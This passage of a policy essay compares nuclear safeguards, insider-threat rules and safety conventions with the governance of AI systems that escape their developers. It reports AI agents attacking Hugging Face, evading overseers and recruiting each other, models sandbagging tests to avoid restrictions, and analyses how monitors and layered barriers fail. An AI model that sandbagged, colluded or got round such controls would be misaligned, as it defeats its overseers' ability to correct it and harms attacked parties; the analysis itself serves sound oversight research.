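If the inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body of 35 states. Under paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153, the Board can call on the state to take an urgent step, such as opening a site. Under paragraph 19, it can act if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", but the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The agency's statute then allows the Board to report to the member states, the UN General Assembly and the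 Security Council, and to cut off technical assistance. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all states, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Under Paragraph 19, the Board can act when the agency cannot rule out a diversion, even if no one has proved that one occurred or identified a culprit. It is then up to the state to provide an answer. This is a useful precedent for AI, since an inspector will often be unable to show what a system has done. However, every remedy in the chain is directed at a government, and suspending assistance to a government achieves nothing if it has lost track of an AI system and wants it back as much as anyone.

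### Iraq and the limits of declarations

In 1991, Iraq exposed a large gap in the method described so far. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order.

After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers than a safeguards agreement does. They uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with electromagnetic separators like those the United States had used in the Second World War. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries carrying this equipment. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that safeguards inspectors had not visited because INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and those buildings contained none.

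Iraq had also started a crash programme in 1990 to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. The material balance would have revealed this at the next inspection, though possibly too late. It could not have revealed the secret enrichment plants, because it only compares a state's declaration with what inspectors find at the declared sites, and at those sites the two matched.

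In principle, the agency had always had the right to look beyond what a state declared, because INFCIRC/153 covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. But the agency lacked information about undeclared places and a practical way into them. In 1993 it began a reform programme, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts this protocol tells the agency about its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites and its exports of specialised equipment, among other things. Inspectors can ask for access to other locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on a site. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect particles of uranium or plutonium, which a laboratory can identify years after the material was handled.

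With the Additional Protocol in force, the International Atomic Energy Agency can look for signs of undeclared activity across the whole state. If it finds none, it can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. It first drew this conclusion in 1999.

The main lesson for AI is that inspectors need to look beyond declared sites. An escaped system would by definition run somewhere undeclared, and its developer, unlike the Iraqi government, could not declare the location even if it wanted to. Inspecting only registered data centres would repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha. Inspectors would need a way to detect traces of unauthorised computing, as swipe samples detect traces of enriched uranium. Unexplained electricity use and server payments are possible traces, but neither identifies what is running as clearly as a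 particle of enriched uranium identifies an enrichment plant.

### When detection deters

Paragraph 28 calls for both detecting diversion and deterring it through the risk of discovery. A simple model shows when that risk is enough to deter a state.

Suppose a state gains b if it cheats undetected and loses c if it is caught, and the inspectors catch it with probability p. The expected result of cheating is (1 − p)b − pc. A state that goes by expected results will refrain if this is negative, which means

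p > b/(b + c)

If the penalty for being caught is as large as the gain from cheating successfully, inspectors need a detection probability above 50% to deter a state. If the penalty is four times the gain, 20% is enough, and if it is only a ninth of the gain, they need 90%. The IAEA commonly plans its sampling for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%. For the plutonium store above, inspectors would need to measure roughly 6 containers to deter a state that fears sanctions and 44 to deter one that barely fears them.

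Nobody knows b or c for a real government, and the IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The model is still useful because it shows that deterrence requires someone who gains from the forbidden act, has something to lose, and knows that inspectors may be watching. Even some human opponents do not meet these conditions. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* points out that timely warning does not transfer directly to terrorists, who are immune to political pressure and may evade capture for a long time. Nuclear security therefore tries to physically stop insiders and thieves.

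A developer whose AI system might escape its control gains nothing from the escape and may lose a great deal. An inspector can instead influence how careful the developer chooses to be. Here b is the money and time the developer saves by skipping a precaution. If a test costs $10 million and being caught without it costs $90 million, the developer has a reason to run the test once the probability of detection exceeds 10%.

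Inspections are useful, but they can reduce the risk only so far. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless developer has a 5% chance per year of losing control of an AI system and a careful one has a 1% chance. Inspections can lower the careless developer's risk from 5% to 1%. A higher chance of detection would not lower it further, because the developer is already doing everything the inspector could ask. Reducing the remaining 1% requires better rules, or someone who notices when a system escapes and stops it.

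Detection might also deter the AI system itself. Some models underperformed on tests when high scores would bring restrictions, and a system that responds to consequences in this way might behave well for as long as it expected misbehavior to be caught. Judging by the formula, though, this deterrence would be fragile. A system that expects its developers to retrain or replace it anyway has little to lose, and as c approaches zero, the required detection probability approaches 100%. A system with several copies running loses little if inspectors find one. A system deterred only by monitoring would also have a reason to wait until the monitoring lapsed.

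### Purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Premise 2 fits chemical weapons law better than it fits nuclear safeguards, because under chemical weapons law the purpose decides whether something is a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical and its precursors as chemical weapons unless a state intends them for permitted purposes and their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Chlorine is therefore legal in a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when a helicopter drops a barrel of it on a town.

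The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention banned chemicals by intended use because a list of banned substances would invite states to invent new ones. A ban based on intended use also covers chemicals that nobody has yet made. The Novichok nerve agents were illegal as weapons long before member states added them to the convention's lists in 2019. These lists, called schedules, mainly determine what states must declare and how much inspection it receives.

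The criterion does not cover harm done without a forbidden purpose. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate and killed thousands of people. The convention did not yet exist, but it would not have applied to the leak, because the plant kept the chemical to make pesticide. Under a similar rule for AI, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have been legal even during the attack, because OpenAI intended them for a test of hacking ability, which is a legitimate purpose.

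The second half of the criterion is more promising. An OPCW inspector cannot observe a purpose, so in practice the inspector checks whether the types and quantities of chemicals make sense for what the state says it is doing. An AI inspector could likewise check whether a system's abilities and access fit its declared use. For example, a hacking test inside a closed environment does not need a route to the internet, so an inspector who found one could object even if no one had bad intentions.

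### Would counting chips work instead?

A defender of the IAEA model can accept most of this and reply that inspectors should count hardware. An AI system that has escaped its developers still needs chips and electricity. Chips are physical objects that nobody can copy like files, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. Inspectors can therefore use the material balance to account for chips, no matter who is misusing them.

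The reply is persuasive for the largest systems. A model that fills a terabyte would need at least 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to hold its weights. Relatively few places have such hardware. According to figures collected in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI runs on.

Gomes, who is mainly concerned with people who misuse freely downloadable models, wants controls built into the chips. A chip could give an inspector proof of what kind of work it is doing, or block large jobs that nobody has approved. He also lists a mechanism that would let only one instance of a model run at a time. This would address the copying problem directly, since a copy that cannot run does no harm, but the weights would have to be unusable on other chips. He argues that chip controls would also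 need software checks, legal liability and an international body that functions like the IAEA.

Smuggling is one weakness. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough to run about 400 copies of the terabyte model. As at the plutonium plant, what went missing was many times the amount that matters.

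The computing power needed to run a model of a given ability also falls over time, while the plutonium needed for a bomb stays within fairly narrow limits, so the IAEA can use the same 8 kg figure for decades. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to the Stanford figures that Gomes quotes. People already run compressed versions of capable models on home computers, outside any monitoring. A threshold that catches every dangerous system this year may miss some in a few years, and lowering it enough to catch them would bring ordinary computers under inspection.

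Inspections also have a political gap, because the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises accept safeguards only by voluntary offer. They list facilities, and the IAEA chooses among them. For 2024, the agency could therefore vouch only for material in "selected facilities" in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Gomes estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15%. If both countries obtained the same exemption for AI, inspectors would have a right of access to about a tenth of that computing power.

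In the July incident, the agents ran on OpenAI's own chips and attacked servers that Hugging Face operated openly. No chip was missing or undeclared at either company, so even a perfect hardware balance would have shown no discrepancy on any day of the attack. Counting chips constrains a system that has to acquire new ones, but not one that acts from inside a registered data centre. To detect that, an inspector would have to know what the chips are running.

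Inspecting what runs on an AI developer's chips would be much more intrusive than an IAEA inspection, because it could reveal almost everything about how the developer makes its product. An inspector who weighs plutonium learns little about how a company works. INFCIRC/153 entitles the IAEA only to the minimum of information it needs and obliges it to protect commercial secrets, and states accepted safeguards partly because of these protections. Developers and their governments would probably resist chip inspections. Chip-level controls that reveal only whether a job is approved might reduce the conflict, but they would have to withstand attack by the AI systems they are meant to limit. One of OpenAI's own research clusters failed to withstand such an attack in July.

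## Nuclear security rules against insiders

Nuclear security pays particular attention to people who already work at the plant, whereas IAEA safeguards, the best-known part of nuclear governance, focus on states. Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They infer that insiders were also responsible for the remaining thefts, in which bulk material was taken without anyone noticing the loss.

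### The convention and its amendment

The main treaty on nuclear security is the 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. Physical protection means measures such as guards, locks and alarms. At first the convention's protection duties covered only material in international transport. In July 2005 its members adopted an amendment that extends them to material in domestic use or storage, and to nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021), the amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016. It took almost eleven years for two-thirds of the members to ratify it.

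The *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Centre for International Law, 2005) requires each state to protect its nuclear material from theft and its facilities from sabotage, to find and recover missing material, and to limit the radiological effects of sabotage. It adds twelve principles, which states must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". For example, a state should license and inspect its plants, keep the regulator independent of anyone who promotes nuclear energy, and give the plant operator the main responsibility for protection. It should also require defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that an adversary has to overcome or get around.

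Only some of the convention's provisions require that a person acted intentionally. Its criminal provisions cover only intentional acts, and it defines sabotage as a deliberate act. If an AI system caused the harm and no human intended it, there would be nobody to prosecute under a similar rule. But the duty to recover material applies to "missing or stolen" material, so a state must start searching before it knows whether anyone stole it. The state must also protect a plant before anything has happened.

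The convention also excludes material and facilities for military purposes. An AI treaty with the same exclusion would leave out the systems that armed forces run.

### Who counts as an insider

The IAEA's guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (current edition 2020) defines an insider as an individual with authorised access to nuclear material, facilities or sensitive information who could commit a malicious act or help with one. Because of the word "could", the term includes loyal staff. The plant director, outside contractors and visiting inspectors are all insiders.

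Insiders have at least one of three advantages over an outsider: access, authority or knowledge. A manager at headquarters who cannot enter the plutonium store might use their authority to issue a false delivery order. A technician may have no authority but know which camera is broken.

The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives for insiders. An "unwitting insider" has no such motive and helps an adversary without realising it, for instance by clicking a malicious link. An AI agent that obeys hidden instructions in a web page is in much the same position.

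The IAEA expects a malicious insider to behave as a strategic adversary. The insider can choose the weakest target and the best moment, trigger an alarm to see how guards respond, or tamper with one device and wait to see whether anyone notices. The insider can also steal amounts too small for the instruments to detect. Someone who removed 50 grams of plutonium a week would have 2 kg after 40 weeks, the threshold for the convention's strictest category of protection.

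### How the measures work together

Suppose a technician wants to steal plutonium from a storage facility. The operator will have checked the technician's identity, work history and references before hiring, and looked for pressures such as debt or addiction. It should repeat these checks during employment, more often for people with greater access. Vetting reduces the number of malicious insiders but cannot remove them all.

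Separation of duties limits what a technician can do alone. One employee may have access to the vault while another authorises each removal and a third keeps the accounts. Operators also restrict access by place, time and information, so a technician's badge opens only certain doors, and only during their shift.

The two-person rule applies inside the vault. Two authorised people must have a clear view of each other and of the material, and both must know enough to recognise a forbidden act and be able to report it in time for someone to stop it. The IAEA warns that the rule fails when the pair become complacent, for example through long friendship, and advises managers to rotate partners.

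If the technician still gets plutonium out of the vault, radiation detectors at the exit may reveal it. Metal detectors stand next to them because a thief might wrap the plutonium in metal shielding to block its radiation. The operator may also notice the loss in the material accounts.

Each measure covers a weakness in another. Vetting may miss a recent convert to a violent cause, but separation of duties means this person needs an accomplice. The two-person rule makes it risky to look for one, because a colleague may report the approach. The IAEA admits that operators find collusion hard to evaluate because so many combinations of insiders are possible. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, insiders regularly conspire in thefts outside the nuclear industry.

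### The sabotage at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, a reactor at the Doel nuclear power plant, near Antwerp in Belgium, shut down automatically. Someone had manually opened a valve meant to drain the steam turbine's lubricating oil in case of fire. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reports that some 65,000 litres drained in 37 minutes. The turbine ran dry and seized, but the reactor was unharmed. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that the saboteur had turned the valve's sign so that it still read "closed", and that the repair and outage cost almost €140 million.

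Investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. No camera covered the valve. The plant had not restricted its access badges closely enough to each person's work, so too many people could enter the area. After seven years the investigating magistrate had charged nobody, and the authorities closed the file in 2022.

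The motive also remains unknown. Federal prosecutors considered terrorism, but a grudge against management was also possible. During the inquiry, it emerged that a man with clearance for the plant's vital areas had left almost two years earlier to fight for the Islamic State. The Nautilus Institute notes that he had nothing to do with the sabotage, but his case raised doubts about the vetting.

The operator, Electrabel, restarted the reactor on 19 December 2014. In *Doel 4*, Electrabel regrets that nobody identified the culprit and lists its changes, including many more cameras, extra locks and areas that staff may no longer enter. The regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), imposed stricter measures on all Belgian nuclear power stations, as The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* reported. According to a Harvard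 report cited in PBS's *Brussels attacks renew concerns over global nuclear security*, the new rules forbade anyone to be alone in specified parts of a plant.

The threat of punishment did not stop the saboteur at Doel, and nobody has been punished for the damage. The regulator could still improve protection without knowing who had opened the valve or why, because a camera or a second person in the room helps against sabotage whatever the motive. Such sabotage is rare, so even a decade without an incident is weak evidence that the new measures work.

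### The AI agent as an insider

Some AI researchers and institutes compare a misaligned AI agent to a malicious insider, because both have legitimate access and can foresee the measures taken against them. An agent that maintains a developer's software may have passwords, permission to run programs and access to internal documents, so barriers against outsiders do not stop it. It may also work out how its overseers will check it, as the agents in the July incident at OpenAI did.

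Much of the IAEA's advice on computer security also applies to AI agents. An operator should give each user only the privileges that the work requires, record what normal network traffic looks like, and investigate departures from it. The operator can also set up false targets and watch for attempts to open them. For an AI agent, the false target could be a file with a fake administrator password, which would expose an agent that tried to use it without giving the agent any access.

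The IAEA also advises operators to assume that someone on the response team could be an adversary. The same concern applies when developers use AI models to monitor other AI models. In the July inquiry, the model that read most of the transcripts had also run some of the attacking agents.

Nuclear plants have one protection that AI developers will find hard to copy. Electrabel's *Security* says the company's best defence against hacking is to keep its plants' operating systems, which are still largely analogue, completely separate from their office networks. A developer can isolate an agent in the same way during a test, but an agent that repairs customers' software needs a connection to that software. Physical barriers help little once that connection exists. The IAEA concedes that they may not delay an insider with valid credentials, and recommends relying more on prevention, detection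 and response.

### Where the comparison fails

An employer can check a technician's record with earlier employers and the police, but a new AI model has no record outside its developer's tests. However, the developer can put the same model through thousands of staged temptations and read the reasoning it writes, which no employer can do with a technician.

But good results in one setting may not hold in another, as OpenAI found when it changed the instructions and software around a model. An AI agent's behaviour can also change as soon as it reads something new. People change too, but usually slowly enough for colleagues to notice, and FANC (2024) gives Belgian operators a list of signs that may indicate a change in an employee's behaviour.

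Human insiders also differ from AI agents in how they can be punished. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to risk detection but not identification, and to stop if identification becomes likely. A camera in a vault therefore deters a technician who fears prison as well as recording what happens. An AI agent cannot go to prison, and the threat of retraining is a weak substitute. The recording would still help the agent's developer, but only if someone looked at it in time.

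The most serious flaw in the comparison is that AI models can be copied. The two-person rule works because the second person may refuse. If one worker in 100 were willing to steal, both members of a random pair would be willing about once in 10,000 pairings. With two copies of one AI model in the same situation, the rate could stay close to one in 100, because whatever leads one copy to cheat will probably lead the other to do the same.

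Copies do not always behave alike, because they receive different text and their output usually has some randomness. In July a few agents withdrew from the attack. But the two-person rule requires the second person to raise the alarm, and none of the July agents is known to have done so.

Separation of duties has a similar problem. A developer could give one copy the password and another the network connection, but this helps only if the copies cannot or will not cooperate. A technician who looks for an accomplice risks being reported, while the July agents openly asked for help and got it within hours. The developer would have to control the channels between agents as strictly as each agent's own access.

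A developer could instead pair an agent with a model from another company. That is probably better than pairing it with a copy of itself, but the two models may share faults if their developers trained them on similar text by similar methods.

A human partner would be more independent but could not keep up. The July agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At ten seconds each, a person working eight hours a day would need 24 days to review them. Human approval therefore seems practical only for a few important steps, such as opening a connection to the internet.

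### Who has to enforce the rules

Under the convention, responsibility for physical protection "rests entirely" with the state. The state inspects the operator, and the IAEA has no right to check either. A state *may* consult the agency about protecting material at home, and the agency sends advisory missions to states that invite them. Its guidance on insiders is not binding. International inspection in nuclear governance therefore deals almost entirely with states, although the security rules also cover threats from insiders.

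The IAEA also depends on states to report security incidents. According to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), 34 of the 145 states that take part in the agency's incident database reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from a total of 147 in 2024. The IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of earlier events. Bunn and Sagan observed in 2014 that operators routinely shared lessons from nuclear accidents but had no comparable practice for security incidents.

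This secrecy exists because an account of how one insider avoided the cameras can help the next one. The convention therefore lets a state withhold information that would endanger its physical protection. AI developers face the same difficulty when they publish how their agents evaded monitoring, because later models may learn from what they publish.

An AI treaty on this pattern could require every state to make its developers restrict and monitor their agents, but no outsider could check whether they did. Similarly, before August 2014, IAEA inspectors were entitled to verify the nuclear fuel at Doel but not to ask why the turbine's oil valve had no camera.

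## Nuclear safety conventions and accidents nobody intended

Unlike the rules on insiders, the main treaties on nuclear safety grew out of an accident. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test of its emergency power supply. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away, and Swedish officials began asking questions. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion. No general treaty had required it to do so sooner. Within five months, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions to fill that gap.

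### Duties to warn and to help

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies to "any accident" that may send a significant amount of radiation across a border from the nuclear facilities of a state or of companies under its jurisdiction. The state must "forthwith notify" the IAEA and the countries at risk, then pass on what it knows about the release, the weather, its protective steps and the "assumed or established cause".

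None of this depends on fault. A government can include a guess at the cause in its first message, so it doesn't have to finish an investigation or identify a culprit before sending it. The convention has no inspections and applies regardless of intent, which contradicts the assumption, used to argue against existing regimes, that they work through inspections aimed at human intent.

States accepted it quickly. It needed only three ratifications and entered into force after a month, while the amendment on physical protection took almost eleven years. It now has 136 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. (The NEA is the Nuclear Energy Agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.)

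The convention lets the state where an accident happens judge whether a release could matter abroad. A state can also exempt itself from arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. No state reported an accident, and Russia's state nuclear company denied one. The amounts were too small to endanger people in Europe, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to report.

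In July 2026, as in 1986, an outsider raised the alarm. But the Soviet authorities had known about their accident and kept quiet, whereas OpenAI did not yet know that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own. A duty to notify discourages concealment but does little when a developer does not know its agents are responsible, so an AI convention would also have to require developers to monitor their agents well enough to detect such incidents.

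The companion treaty, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (IAEA, 1986), lets a state ask others for experts and equipment whether or not the accident began on its territory. The states it asks must answer promptly, but they may refuse. A similar rule would let a country with a runaway AI system on its servers seek help before anyone knew where the system came from.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

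Unlike these two conventions, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) sets out in general terms how states should prevent accidents. It covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, not military or research reactors.

Suppose a company wants to build a reactor in a country that has joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The country must have a regulator with enough authority, staff and money, effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The company needs a licence, which the regulator can suspend or revoke. It must assess the safety of the site and the design before construction, and show that the finished plant meets the requirements before starting the reactor. As licence holder, the company has prime responsibility for safety, and the state must ensure that the company meets that responsibility. The company must also report significant incidents to the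 regulator and keep the safety assessment up to date throughout the plant's life.

At least every three years, each state sends the others a report on how it has carried out its duties. The others submit written questions and then discuss the report with that state's representatives in Vienna. These discussions are confidential, and the parties publish only a summary that all of them accept.

The preamble describes the treaty as an "incentive Convention". It relies on all states' interest in avoiding accidents and their reluctance to look careless to their peers. The IAEA serves as the secretariat but gains no right to inspect plants. The treaty sets no penalty for states that neglect their reactors, and states that disagree about what it requires consult each other at a meeting. The obligations are based largely on safety principles that the IAEA had published in 1993, which probably made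 them easier to accept.

### Grading accidents and paying for them

Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the NEA introduced in 1990, to tell the public how serious an accident is. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is a 7, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 is a 5. Countries can also use the scale to rate near misses, such as an event that hurt nobody but left few protections in working order.

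The country where a nuclear event happens rates it on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, often before it knows much. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then at 5, and a month later at 7. The IAEA does not use the scale for malicious acts. An AI scale with the same exclusion would leave an incident unrated if investigators suspected that a person had acted maliciously. Even an imperfect scale, however, would help readers interpret reports that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

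The OECD NEA's *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022) places liability alongside safety, security and safeguards in its model of nuclear law. Under the liability conventions, the operator pays for nuclear damage even if it did nothing wrong. Victims can claim only from the operator, so they don't have to work out whether, for example, a valve manufacturer was at fault. In return, the law may cap what the operator owes, and the operator must carry insurance up to the cap.

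The liability caps are low compared with the damage from the worst accidents. The 1997 *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* requires each member to secure at least 300 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), about $400 million, though a state could set half that amount for the first ten years. Members add public money beyond this minimum. Fukushima's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has paid over ¥10 trillion in compensation, well over a hundred times the minimum, because Japanese law sets no cap. The Soviet Union had joined no liability convention and paid other countries nothing for Chernobyl.

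Strict liability would suit AI agents. Under it, Hugging Face could claim compensation from OpenAI without proving carelessness, and no court would have to decide whether the agents had goals of their own. A cap on liability is harder to defend, because the company best placed to prevent the worst outcomes would pay less for them. A model that anyone can download also has many operators, most of them uninsured.

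### Fukushima, the Vienna Declaration and the 2026 review

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and its emergency generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site and left only one of 13 generators working. TEPCO had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres. Three reactors overheated and their cores melted.

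Japan informed the IAEA of the Fukushima accident the day it happened, so the duty to notify worked. The Convention on Nuclear Safety was less effective. Japan had joined it and submitted its national reports, yet its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which is hard to reconcile with the convention's rule that regulation be separate from promotion. Engineers at TEPCO, the plant's operator, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but the company had not raised its defences. Other states could have asked about either problem at a review meeting, but they could not have required Japan to fix it. Japan set up a separate regulator in 2012.

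Switzerland then proposed a binding amendment. It would have required new plants to be able to prevent long-term contamination of the surrounding area, and owners to upgrade existing plants towards the same goal, which was the expensive part. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed it. In February 2015 a diplomatic conference failed to reach consensus on the amendment and instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. Under the declaration, new plants should still meet the Swiss aim, but existing plants should get only "reasonably practicable" improvements.

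At the most recent review meeting, in April 2026, the parties recalled their commitment to the declaration. The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety gives a fair idea of how seriously states take the process. The parties submitted 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered. However, 11 of the 98 parties did not attend, 13 sent no report, and 11 sent theirs late. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports matter less than they might seem to. But China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, reported late. Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, is not a party.

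One party told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. The party was evidently Ukraine, which lost its Zaporizhzhia plant to Russian forces in 2022. Some parties disputed the account and some were sending aid to affected plants, but the convention has no procedure for getting a plant back.

The parties meet next in April 2029. A three-year review cycle suits reactors, which take years to build and run for decades. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a peer review of AI models every three years would mostly cover models no longer in use.

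### Defence in depth and common causes

Like the rules on physical protection, the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires defence in depth. Suppose a plant has three barriers, and each fails once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million demands. Now suppose that on one demand in 1,000 a single event, such as a flood, defeats all three. The joint probability becomes

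0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

If three safety barriers each have a one in 100 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million. A flood that defeats all three and has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring makes joint failure a thousand times more likely. A fourth barrier of the same quality would lower the chance of independent joint failure to one in 100 million, but if the flood defeats that barrier too, the chance of losing them all stays at one in 1,000.

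Fukushima shows how misleading it can be to assume that backup generators fail independently. If each of a dozen generators failed once in 100 demands, independently of the others, all twelve would fail together once in 10²⁴ demands. But many of the generators at Fukushima, or the switchgear they needed, were in basements near the sea, and one wave reached nearly all of them.

An AI system that looks for gaps in every barrier at once resembles that wave more than a dozen separate breakdowns, because a single search can make the barriers fail together. An agent that gets through one barrier can use what it finds there, such as a password, against the next, whereas a stuck valve does not make a pump more likely to break. The agent may also wait until several barriers are weak.

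Such a search can also start again after it fails. Suppose 20,000 agents each test the three barriers once. If the barriers fail independently, there is about a 2% chance that at least one agent gets through. With the common cause, about 20 get through on average. One may be enough if the agents share what they learn, as they did in July.

OpenAI has since adopted the principle. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, meant to back each other up when one fails. The company now cuts its training clusters off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a sensible test, but a model that would exploit a gap might also not report it, so the test and the barrier would fail for the same reason. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), considers it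 an open question whether protective measures designed today will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

Nuclear engineers reduce the risk that one event will disable several barriers by using different kinds of barriers and keeping them apart, for example by putting a spare generator on a hill. An AI developer could combine a software filter with a disconnected cable and a monitor from another company. Defeating all three would take three different methods. This lowers the risk of all three failing together, but nobody can say by how much, because a new AI model has no record like the geological traces engineers use to estimate how often tsunamis occur.

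### How well the regime fits AI

Of the regimes discussed so far, this one is the closest precedent for an AI system that acts against its developers. An event triggers its duties, and the operator remains responsible whatever caused the event. Under such a rule, a developer could not excuse itself by saying its agents had acted on their own. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety took the same position in April 2026 on AI inside the nuclear industry, where they want prime responsibility to stay with the operating organisations.

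Three American agencies have already written something similar. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they published voluntary practices in October 2026 for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies ask developers to share information on these incidents and on near misses. However, an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so a developer has to rule out an attacker before it can be sure the definition applies. Under the nuclear convention, by contrast, a state can report an accident before it has found the cause.

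The case against the nuclear precedent begins with the physical limits on a reactor accident. A reactor holds a known amount of fuel, so engineers can calculate the most radioactive material it could release. The fuel still gives off around 6% of the reactor's full power as heat just after shutdown and about half a percent a day later, so engineers know how much cooling it needs and that the need will shrink. Nobody can set a comparable limit on what an AI model might do, particularly once it has new tools or other agents to work with.

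The usual methods of hazard analysis also fit AI badly. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that these methods work when failures come from broken parts and the system does not learn. They recommend a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the states that could lead to them, then maps what controls what. This can reveal a danger even when every part works as it was trained or designed to. They do not offer the method as a remedy for misalignment, and they leave open whether it would work for far more capable systems.

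Finally, no agreed test shows that an AI model is safe. The nearest thing to a proposal came on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want developers to show sufficient protective measures before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would turn on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. To set the thresholds they suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations:

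perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A model that gives every token in the text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model scores lower.

A model's perplexity score depends on how the laboratory splits text into tokens. If a second laboratory splits the same text into 25% more tokens, a model that predicts the whole text equally well scores about 3. Measuring perplexity per character would remove this distortion, but not others. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The Greek site adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's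 published values, which come from its internal code. Because perplexity measures ability, a regulator could use it to decide when to ask for proof of safety, but not as the proof itself.

### Safety cases before training

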